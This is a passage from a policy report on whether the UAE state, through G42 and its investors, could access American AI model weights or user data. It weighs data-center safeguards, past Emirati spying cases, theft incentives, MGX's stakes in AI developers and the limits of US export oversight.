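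| RTE ban on Chinese staff | G42 | Auditors and both governments | China | No protection |
| COP | G42 | American partners, using G42's data | China | Little protection |
| RTE access controls, logs and separation | G42 | Auditors and both governments | Any outsider | Little protection if G42 cooperates |
| "Vault within a vault" | Microsoft, if it built one | Microsoft | Any outsider | Makes secret entry harder |
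| Outbound traffic limits | Whoever runs the network | The developer, if it can see the traffic | Any outsider | Slow a network theft, but not removal by hand |
| Confidential computing with keys abroad | The developer | The developer, through attestation | The host state, as well as outsiders | Strong against administrators, weaker against physical tampering |
| Keeping the weights abroad | The developer | The developer | The host state, as well as outsiders | No copy in the UAE to steal |

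Combining safeguards would help more than one would expect from the table. With confidential computing, an attacker has to tamper with the hardware, and a vault with an alarm makes tampering harder to hide. If the developer also keeps storage devices out of the vault and limits outbound traffic, even an attacker who tampers successfully will struggle to remove the model. The combination works best when the developer or an American operator runs every measure itself.

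### Do the arrangements mainly guard against China?

American officials have said much more about China than about the UAE. At the hearing where Helberg praised the COP, members asked how to keep American chips out of China. Helberg replied that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China. G42 told Semafor that its security would stop chips from reaching China. CSIS advised caution, but it also wanted American officials to ask what the Emirati government was doing to separate its other technology companies from China.

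The July 2026 export rule treats the Emirati state as a trusted customer. It lets the UAE's armed forces receive advanced chips and lifts several restrictions on supplying and supporting missile-related work there, as the Skadden lawyers Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. That may make sense for Washington, since the UAE is a military partner and China is a rival. But a developer has different interests, because it loses control of a stolen model even if the thief is a friendly government.

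Defenders of the arrangements could fairly reply that good security works against everyone. A locked door stops an Emirati spy as well as a Chinese one, and a camera records both. Any serious security program includes vetting, separation and monitoring, whoever the likely thief is.

At a G42 site, people who work for Tahnoon decide who gets a key, who passes the vetting and which alarms to investigate. The same controls would protect much better against the Emirati state if an American operator ran them.

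The published arrangements mainly guard against China and ordinary intruders. OpenAI and Microsoft have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret, so the unpublished arrangements could be better. The companies may already hold their keys abroad and run their own cameras, but customers and other developers cannot assume that they do.

G42 could make its own controls more useful by letting outsiders help run them. It could send copies of entry logs and camera footage straight to the developer in the United States, so that nobody in Abu Dhabi could delete the only copy. It could also let American inspectors visit without notice. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often substitute for technical checks that are not ready yet.

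Interviews and whistleblower programs have also been recommended. Foreign technicians could lose their residence permits for speaking up, so the developer would have to offer them a safe way to report and probably a job somewhere else.

The UAE might see American inspectors as an insult to its sovereignty, but it already lets US customs officers inspect travelers and enforce American law at a facility in Abu Dhabi.

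## Would the Emirati state use such access?

The Emirati state has spied through technology companies before, mostly on critics, rival governments and its own residents. There is no public evidence that it has taken an AI model from an American partner, and today it would risk much more than it would gain by doing so. User data is at greater risk than model weights, because collecting it would resemble the state's past spying. The risk to model weights would grow if the UAE's leaders expected to lose access to American AI, or if a model could give them a large advantage in a war.

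### ToTok

ToTok, a free messaging and calling app, became popular in the UAE in 2019. That December, The New York Times' *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool* reported that the Emirati government was using it to try to track its users' conversations, movements and relationships. The newspaper relied on its own investigation and on American officials who knew of a classified intelligence assessment. According to Engadget's *Messaging app ToTok is reportedly a spying tool for the UAE* (2019), the app tracked people's locations under the guise of showing them the weather.

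The state helped make ToTok popular. The UAE bans internet calls on WhatsApp, Skype and similar services, but its regulators quickly approved ToTok, and state-linked media promoted it. Millions of people downloaded the app and gave it access to their microphones, photos and locations, according to the Associated Press' *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok*. The government therefore did not need to hack their phones to get this information.

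Company filings connected ToTok to G42 and to people close to Sheikh Tahnoon. G42 was the app's only registered shareholder, although ToTok's co-creator, Giacomo Ziani, said there was another large investor, whom he would not name. Bill Marczak, a computer scientist at Berkeley, identified G42's only listed director as the public relations manager of Tahnoon's office. He also found that Tahnoon's adopted son was the sole director of Breej Holding, the developer listed in Apple's app store. Records of two of the companies disappeared from the public register after suspicions arose and reappeared after the Associated Press asked about them. The registry blamed a "data migration" problem.

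Peng Xiao was already G42's chief executive and had previously run Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati security company DarkMatter. The Senate Banking Democrats write that he ran the app itself, but the Associated Press established only that he ran the company that owned it.

Everyone involved denied the spying. Ziani said ToTok did not collect conversation data and that he knew nothing of any links to Emirati intelligence. G42 said it had no connection to DarkMatter "whatsoever" and did not answer further questions. The UAE's telecommunications regulator said the country's laws prohibit unlawful interception, according to Arab News' *UAE denies developing popular Mideast app as spy tool* (2019). Apple and Google removed the app anyway, and Google cited a "policy issue," according to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019). The American assessment is still classified, so outsiders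 cannot check what the government did with the data.

If the American officials were right, the state steered people toward a service its allies owned and then read what passed through it. A chatbot could be even more useful for this than a messaging app, because people ask it for advice on work, health and politics. G42 has a similar opportunity when it resells American AI services. But ToTok is weak evidence about whether the state would steal models, since nobody has accused the app's owners of taking a partner's technology.

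### DarkMatter and Project Raven

In January 2019, Reuters revealed that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had worked for the UAE in a hacking program called Project Raven. Their targets included the emir of Qatar, foreign officials, journalists and human rights activists such as Ahmed Mansoor. One of their tools, Karma, could get into an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. Lori Stroud, a former National Security Agency analyst on the team, told Reuters that the program had also targeted Americans. Anwar Gargash, an Emirati minister, replied that the UAE had a "cyber capability" but did not use it against American citizens or friendly countries.

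An American contractor, CyberPoint, ran the project at first. According to Reuters, Emirati officials became uncomfortable with foreigners controlling such a sensitive program, and in 2016 they moved it to DarkMatter. The American staff had to choose between joining DarkMatter and going home.

In September 2021 three of those who joined, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to settle American criminal charges. The Justice Department said they had provided hacking services to the UAE without the required export license. They had worked on systems that used an American technology company's servers to break into phones. The department also said that after changing employers, they had sought continued access to their former employer's export-controlled information.

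This last allegation is the closest the public record comes to a state-linked company taking technology from an American partner. The information would have come through people who had worked for both companies, which would be harder for a partner to stop than a break-in. A developer in Abu Dhabi should therefore consider what its engineers could take with them if G42 hired them. But the settlement concerned three Americans' conduct and did not establish that the Emirati government had ordered them to obtain the information.

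According to CSIS, DarkMatter dissolved after the 2019 scandal and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. That absorption is hard to reconcile with G42's denial of any connection, unless it came after the denial. DarkMatter's founder, Faisal Al Bannai, now sits on Abu Dhabi's AI council with Tahnoon and Peng Xiao.

The state still closely watches what people say online. Ali's *How AI helped the UAE fight fake news during recent attacks* quotes an official as saying that the authorities used AI during the attacks on the country to monitor posts that targeted the UAE's reputation. Such monitoring does not require a stolen model, but it suggests that the security services would find a record of chatbot conversations useful.

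### Is there evidence of access to American models or data?

No public evidence shows that the Emirati state has obtained Microsoft's or OpenAI's model weights, or their customers' data, from systems in the UAE. This is only mildly reassuring, because such access would be hard to detect and whoever detected it might not disclose it. Microsoft might prefer to settle the matter quietly, and American intelligence agencies would probably classify what they knew.

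The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against secret access if such access would be likely to become public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone initially sees a 10% chance that the state has secretly obtained weights or user data. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 8% if the public would learn of such access one time in five, and to about 1% if it would learn nine times in ten.

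The first figure is probably more accurate for a quiet request to G42. Project Raven operated for years before Reuters described it. The intelligence about G42 and Chinese missiles stayed secret for about three years. ToTok became known sooner, but it was on millions of phones, where independent researchers could examine it.

There has also been little time for a theft. OpenAI's weights have probably been in the UAE for only about a year, and Stargate UAE has not yet opened. The CIA's investigation of G42 focused mainly on leaks to China, and the Jerusalem Post's summary of it includes no finding on whether Tahnoon would take a model for the UAE.

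Reuters learned about Project Raven partly from Americans who had worked on it. A theft at a site with many American engineers might become public the same way. At one of G42's own clusters, fewer people would be able to notice a theft and safely talk about it.

### The Emirati government's account

The UAE says it has protected American technology for many years. The UAE Embassy in Washington points to GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker with Emirati backing that has made classified chips for American defense programs for over 15 years. It also cites the two countries' 2009 agreement to cooperate on nuclear energy, and the UAE's decision in January 2026 to join Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on economic security. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba says the UAE is "all in on American tech" and "not hedging."

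Emirati officials and executives have kept to this message since the war with Iran began. Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba called the partnership "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, 2026, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*). Talal Al Kaissi, who now runs G42's subsidiary Core42, has rejected "inaccurate" commentary about the July export rule. His company expects the UAE's new status to strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

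The comparison with GlobalFoundries is of limited help. The embassy places the company in New York and Vermont, where American police and courts have authority over the factories and an Emirati shareholder cannot send officers into the building. A foreign developer in Abu Dhabi is subject to Emirati police and courts.

The nuclear agreement is better evidence because it concerns the UAE's conduct on its own territory. The UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two main routes to material for a bomb, and it has built a nuclear power industry without doing either. But international inspectors can visit the reactors and count the fuel. G42's data centers have no comparable inspectors, who in any case could not count copies of a model.

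The UAE's record looks worse where the United States could not inspect. Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE* reports that the UAE refused to let American officials into the part of an Abu Dhabi base where American intelligence believed Chinese personnel were stationed. In 2021 the UAE reportedly stopped work on a Chinese military port near Abu Dhabi at the United States' request, but leaked American documents indicated that it restarted a year later.

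These reports rest on anonymous officials and leaked intelligence, so they could be wrong. If they are right, the UAE's leaders have been willing to hide something important from their main ally, and a copied model would be easier to hide than a port.

### Reasons for restraint

The UAE depends on the United States for the chips it would need to use a stolen model. The July rule lets it buy them without a license, but the American government could reverse that rule. According to Just Security, the rule may be vulnerable if regional relationships shift or new leaders take office in Washington. The UAE also relies on American companies for spare parts and software updates, and on American forces for part of its defense against Iran.

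The United States promised the UAE F-35 fighter jets in 2020, but the sale stalled under the Biden administration because of the UAE's ties to China, according to Middle East Eye. A proven theft from OpenAI would probably cause a much bigger dispute, because it would directly harm one of America's most important companies.

A stolen model would also lose some of its value every few months, as developers released better ones. To keep up, the state would have to steal again and risk discovery each time. It would need skilled engineers to run and adapt the model, and most of the UAE's AI workers come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the country's AI talent studied there. Foreign engineers might refuse to work on a stolen model, or leave the country and talk about it.

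The state can already do a lot with American models as a paying customer. Abu Dhabi's November agreements with OpenAI cover government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

For most government work, buying access is easier than stealing a model. The customer gets the newest version, technical support and a supplier to hold responsible when the model fails. Stealing a model would mainly help with work that OpenAI would refuse to do or that the state wanted to hide from OpenAI, such as hacking, spying on dissidents or planning military operations.

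### Reasons to take a copy

The same dependence gives the UAE a reason to want its own copy of American models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how quickly access to them can end, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a government can withdraw access without regard to alliances. A secret copy would keep working after such an order, and even after a complete break with the United States.

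A state can prepare for a cutoff by lawful means. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbors and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, in reserve. The UAE is already diversifying to some extent. Just Security notes that MGX has increased its investment in a data center near Paris for Mistral, the leading French AI developer, and interprets this as a sign of interest in options beyond the American and Chinese systems.

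The lawful alternatives are not as good, however. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with the best closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program through a known flaw, 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
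| Completed attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. A state that stole a closed model could also remove its safeguards, so the table shows roughly what a state would gain by stealing one instead of downloading an open model. The advantage was large in July, but Woodward and Rogoyski think it is shrinking.

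Tahnoon may value a leading model more than most officials would. A foreign government official told CSIS that Tahnoon expects AI to be able to do any human job in the near future, and that he sees this as a revolution in national security as well as the economy. Tahnoon has not said so publicly. If he believes it, he might think having a copy is worth a considerable risk.

The UAE has also faced few consequences for some of its past spying. After Project Raven, the Justice Department punished three Americans, while the Emirati government kept its partnership with the United States. G42 owned ToTok when American officials called the app a spying tool, and Microsoft invested in G42 less than five years later. The US government reacted much more strongly to G42's ties with China. Emirati leaders could reasonably conclude that the United States would respond less harshly to spying on users than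 to helping China. They would be unwise to assume the same about stealing a model, because nobody has tested how the United States would respond to that.

Some former American officials doubt the UAE's loyalty. "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US," one told Middle East Eye in November 2025. The official was anonymous and was talking about China, so the remark is only modest evidence about theft for the UAE's own use. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argues more generally that the UAE is hedging because the United States can protect its shipping but cannot secure its economic future. The ambassador's claim that the UAE is not hedging may be true of AI chips, but it does not describe Emirati foreign policy well.

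A copy could also be valuable to share or trade. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* that the risk of sensitive American technology leaking to adversaries through the Gulf was "very real." He was not accusing the UAE of planning this, but a government that held a secret copy could pass it on without the developer's consent.

### When the balance would change

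A simple model can show what would have to change. Suppose the state keeps the copy even if the United States detects the theft. Theft is then worthwhile if the value of the copy is greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss the state would suffer if caught. The highest chance of being caught that the state would accept is therefore the value divided by the loss. The numbers below are invented, and the value includes only what a stolen copy adds to lawful access and open models.

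| Situation | Value of a copy | Cost of being caught | Theft pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good relations with Washington | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| The UAE expects to lose access soon | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| Washington has already cut off chips and models | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| A model could decide a war | 25 | 50 | 50% |

The state would have the least to lose from using its access after a complete break, but by then the developer might have deleted its weights or withdrawn the keys. The more dangerous time is shortly before, when the UAE's leaders expect a break and the model is still in the data centre. A developer that waits for an open dispute before removing its best model could act too late.

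A dispute with Washington could start over G42's export approval, which expires in April 2027, or over Iran. Tahnoon reportedly helped repair relations with Iran after its attacks on the UAE, according to The Week's *Who is Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan?* (2026). The Emirati foreign ministry denied reports that the UAE had delivered $3 billion to Iran during the talks. Because Iran is its neighbor, the UAE may want a settlement that Washington opposes. If the American government responded by threatening the UAE's access to AI, a secret copy would become more valuable.

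The military value of such access could persuade the Emirati state to use it even while relations were good. Woodward and Rogoyski note Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model found, on its own, critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Karma depended on a flaw of this kind in Apple's software. A state that ran such a model privately could look for new flaws without telling the developer which phones or networks it wanted to enter. During a war, the UAE could use those flaws against Iran's missile forces.

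The UAE could first ask the United States for help. The American government might allow a developer to provide a military version of its model, especially for use against a common enemy, and the UAE would then have little reason to steal one. The UAE would be most tempted to steal if the United States refused to share a militarily decisive model, or if the UAE wanted to use the model against a country that the United States was protecting.

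User data is different, because the state could collect it in small amounts and stop at any time. It might want only one journalist's questions or one foreign company's negotiating plans. The state has wanted this kind of information before, and Washington has punished it only lightly for collecting it. So it might well use this access even while relations with the United States were good.

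## Do the partner's investments and political ties weaken outside checks?

The main outside checks on G42 are the American developers, which can report a breach or leave, and the US government, which can punish a breach. Sheikh Tahnoon has financial ties to both. His investment company, MGX, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and a company linked to him bought 49% of a cryptocurrency business that President Trump's family helped found. The shares give MGX little formal power over the developers, and nobody has proved that the purchase changed American policy. But early evidence of a quiet theft is usually weak, and these ties give the developers and the government more to lose if they accuse Tahnoon's companies on such evidence.

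### Emirati shares in American developers

G42 and Mubadala launched MGX in 2024, and MGX now owns part of OpenAI, a G42 customer. MGX has published little about what it paid for the stake.

| Developer | Date | MGX's role | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Co-led a $30 billion round | Hundreds of millions of dollars, according to people familiar with the talks |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | "Significant" investor in a $65 billion round | Not published |
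| OpenAI | November 2026 | Took part in the first $11 billion of a round | Not published; reportedly billions from a group of Emirati investors |
| xAI | By February 2026 | Shareholder | Not published |

The February figures come from EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio* and Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). Anthropic (2026) named MGX as an investor in the May round. SpaceX now owns xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

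Emirati money probably matters most to OpenAI. In October, OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion, and MGX was discussing a group of Emirati funds that might provide up to $10 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi’s MGX and BlackRock*). OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion but settled for $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The Emirati group was likely to be the largest investor, while SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing a few hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report (界面新闻, 2026, *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*).

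Even so, the $10 billion in new shares is only about 0.8% of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. MGX already owned some shares, but it is not known to have a board seat at OpenAI or Anthropic.

No one has published what information MGX receives. Large investors in private companies usually see financial statements and spending plans, so MGX might learn where a developer intends to build data centers and how badly it needs money. Investors would not normally receive model weights or users' conversations.

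### What limits MGX's influence

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company will generally elect most of the board. A company that the founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to stockholders. Some shares, mostly those of strategic business partners, carry no votes. MGX therefore could not outvote the founders, whichever kind of share it holds.

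Since a 2025 reorganization, a nonprofit foundation has had the right to appoint OpenAI's directors. That should also keep a minority investor from taking control, though OpenAI is not known to have published specific limits on Emirati investors.

An investor still has influence over a company that will want more of its money, whatever the voting rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point in a message to staff that leaked in July 2025. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money the year before on national security grounds, but Amodei now wanted access to the region's capital, which he put at $100 billion or more. He said any Gulf investment should be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial." He also wrote that the hope of money in later rounds could give investors "some soft power" and make their other requests harder to refuse (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf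 Investment*).

Anthropic is now in a good position to refuse such requests. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It has no known contract with G42, so MGX's investment has not visibly led it to put its models in G42's buildings. But it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and it may want Gulf money again.

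OpenAI has more reason to keep its investors happy. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company has committed over $665 billion to chips and data centers and does not plan to list its shares until 2027. A few billion dollars from Abu Dhabi would pay for very little of those commitments. But OpenAI had raised barely a third of its $30 billion target by early November, and if its largest investor withdrew, other investors would want to know why.

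### OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi

On November 2, four days before news of the funding broke, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. One was the oil and gas project with ADNOC and G42. Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*, describes the other three:

- **Government.** OpenAI's models will help officials check applications for permits and certificates against Abu Dhabi's rules. A pilot on food imports is already running.
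- **Investment.** Mubadala will use AI to analyze investments, working with OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42.
- **Sales.** Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to Emirati government offices, businesses and schools, and building products for large organizations.

The government pilot runs on chips inside the UAE, through what OpenAI calls its local inference service. This is further evidence that some of OpenAI's weights are already in the country, even though Stargate UAE has not opened yet.

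No public evidence shows that OpenAI signed these agreements to get MGX's investment, or that MGX invested because of them. Abu Dhabi wants AI and OpenAI wants customers, so they might well have made the same deals without any fundraising. Either way, the effect on OpenAI's independence is similar, because MGX's founders, G42 and Mubadala, also do business with OpenAI. G42 is its landlord and sales partner, and Mubadala is now a customer. If OpenAI left the UAE over a breach, it could lose all of these relationships at once.

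### Why a developer might wait before reporting a breach

Suppose OpenAI's engineers notice unexplained traffic leaving a data center in Abu Dhabi. It could be theft, but a software fault is more likely. To find out, they might need Khazna's entry logs, and asking for them would reveal their suspicion to Tahnoon's group. They could ask American investigators for help first, but if the request became public and they were wrong, OpenAI would have accused an investor's sister company of a theft that never happened.

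How sure OpenAI should be of a theft before it calls the investigators depends on the likely harm from reporting or waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early report prevents 9 units of harm if the theft is real, and causes 1 unit in wasted time and embarrassment if it isn't. Reporting is then worthwhile once the chance of theft is above 10%. If a false alarm would also upset the largest investor in an unfinished funding round, and so cause 9 units of harm instead of 1, the company would wait until the chance of theft was above 50%. That would give the thief more time.

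User data is a worse case, because most of the harm falls on the users. If an early report benefits the company by only 1 unit and a false alarm still harms it by 9, the company would wait until it was 90% sure there had been a breach. Breach notification laws limit its freedom to wait, but a company that isn't sure may not have to notify anyone yet.

OpenAI would still have strong reasons to act on a suspected theft of its weights. Its models account for much of its value, and losing 1% of that value would exceed the total investment the Emirati funds were discussing. It would probably withdraw its keys and start investigating at once. Investors' money is more likely to affect whether OpenAI tells the US government, its users and other developers about the suspected theft.

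MGX's stake in OpenAI also gives Tahnoon a reason to protect the company. If a leak cut OpenAI's value by 10%, an investor with 0.8% of the company would lose about $1 billion. The risk of such a loss would discourage him from letting a stolen model spread, but a copy the state kept secret would not affect the share price.

OpenAI's planned listing could make it harder for the company to keep a cyberattack quiet. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This depends on the rule still being in force when OpenAI lists, and the company could take its time deciding whether an attack is material.

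A developer could also adopt a rule in advance requiring its security team to report a suspected breach to American authorities within, say, 48 hours, without consulting anyone who works on fundraising. None of the developers is known to have such a rule for the UAE.

### World Liberty Financial and Binance

Tahnoon is tied to the US government through World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Trump and his sons launched it in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's envoy to the Middle East, and two of Witkoff's sons. The Senate Banking Democrats describe the deals in their 2026 report, relying mostly on newspaper investigations, especially one by the Wall Street Journal.

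Four days before Trump took office in January 2025, Aryam Investment 1, a company the Journal connected to Tahnoon, secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Two of G42's seven directors, Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board. A G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became its chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

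In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX would invest $2 billion in Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, and pay in USD1, World Liberty's digital currency. USD1 is a *stablecoin*, a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar. The issuer receives a dollar for each token and can earn interest on it until someone cashes in the token. In July 2025, Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1. At 4% interest, the dollars behind those tokens would earn $80 million a year, and Bloomberg calculated that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that.

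The World Liberty purchase had a fixed price, but the income from USD1 continues only while someone holds the tokens. Binance can cash in its tokens, so Binance and its investors, including MGX, have some continuing influence over how much the president's family earns.

The White House has said in general that the president has no conflicts of interest because his children manage his businesses. World Liberty has denied that the Emirati investment was connected to American policy. The Senate Democrats' report includes no reply from either.

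### Ten policy decisions and what they prove

The Senate Democrats list ten events since the World Liberty purchase that they say benefited the UAE. Their document is partisan, and they had no special access to private records because they were in the minority when they published it and could not issue subpoenas on their own. The right-hand column below gives facts that complicate their argument.

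| Date | Event | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | A Treasury-led committee approves G42's investment in Cerebras, an American chip company | The review began under Biden |
| May 8, 2025 | Treasury announces faster reviews for some foreign investors | Not only for the UAE |
| May 13, 2025 | The Commerce Department drops the AI diffusion rule | The change applied worldwide |
| May 13, 2025 | The State Department approves a $1.4 billion arms sale | The UAE was already a Major Defense Partner |
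| May 14, 2025 | Preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips a year | Four-fifths were for American companies |
| May 29, 2025 | The SEC drops its lawsuit against Binance | It dropped cases against other crypto companies too |
| October 22, 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | Binance had its own ties to World Liberty |
| November 19, 2025 | The Commerce Department approves 35,000 chips for G42 | It approved chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain too |
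| January 22, 2026 | MGX gets 15% of TikTok's American business | Congress had required ByteDance to sell |
| February 23, 2026 | G42 announces its role in a State Department program | This was G42's announcement, not a policy decision |

The order of events is consistent with the accusation that Tahnoon paid for favors, but also with the administration wanting to sell more chips and weapons to a rich ally. To prove an exchange, investigators would need a message, a witness or an internal record showing that an official acted because of the money. The Senate Democrats have published no such evidence. They put "corruption" on the cover, but in their summary they say only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

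The approval of Saudi Arabia's Humain suggests that a Gulf company could get chips without buying part of World Liberty. But the American Security Project, a Washington research institute, notes reports of business deals between the Trump family and Gulf leaders more broadly, so Saudi Arabia may not be a clean comparison. The institute also worries that such deals prevent full consideration of security risks (*The United States' Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*).

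The Senate Democrats' list ends before July 2026, when G42 got its exemption from chip licenses and MGX was promised favorable reviews. In the rule, BIS cited close military and commercial ties and the UAE's commitment to its own export controls. Those reasons would be plausible even without any payment.

American safeguards already did not adequately address the Emirati state in 2024, before any of these deals, so Tahnoon's payments cannot explain that gap. They could make it harder to close.

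The partner's investments and political ties could weaken outside checks without any bargain. Suppose a BIS official finds signs that G42 let an Emirati agency into a room with American servers. The official would have to bring the finding to superiors who work for a president whose family has earned millions from G42's chairman. Even if nobody ordered the official to drop the matter, the official might wait for better evidence, as a developer might.

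The next test will probably be G42's export approval, which expires in April 2027. If the Commerce Department extends it, outsiders will struggle to tell why unless the department publishes its reasons. The department could make its decision more credible by first having career staff write a public assessment of G42's compliance.

### Can BIS inspect the data centers?

BIS has an "Export Control Officer presence" in the UAE, according to the Federal Register notice of the July rule. The notice does not give the number of officers. An officer can usually visit a buyer and check that the chips are where they should be. These visits are useful for catching smugglers but would not reveal a copied model.

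BIS had few resources even before the July rule. It lost staff to layoffs in 2025 and $20 million from its budget, according to the American Security Project. The Commerce Department then asked Congress to raise the budget from $171 million to $303 million for fiscal year 2026. Even the larger sum would have to cover export controls worldwide, while Microsoft plans to spend an average of more than $2 billion a year in the UAE alone.

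BIS expects the July rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, which will save it some work. A single application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Exporters must still keep records, and they must electronically file details of each shipment of sensitive products to approved recipients under the STA exception. BIS can still track many of the goods, but it will learn less about how the recipients protect them.

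A larger budget would mainly help BIS find missing chips and unapproved buyers. To check for Emirati state involvement, BIS would also need the right to inspect server rooms without notice and inspectors who understand how AI models are stored.

### What Congress could add

Congress has less say over chip exports than over arms sales. The president must notify Congress of large arms sales, and members can try to block them. Two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sara Jacobs, tried to block the May 2025 arms sale to the UAE. Chip exports have no equivalent procedure. BIS also put the July rule into effect without seeking public comment, which the law doesn't require for export control rules.

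In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on renting chips over the internet. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales.

Both bills are mainly about China. BIS could perhaps use the first to restrict what Emirati agencies do with rented chips, but neither bill would require a data center in Abu Dhabi to report an Emirati official's request for a model. Congress could require American companies to report such requests to the intelligence committees as well as the Commerce Department. A developer would then have a legal reason to disclose a request even when an investor would rather it didn't, and members of both parties would learn of the request without relying on the president's appointees.
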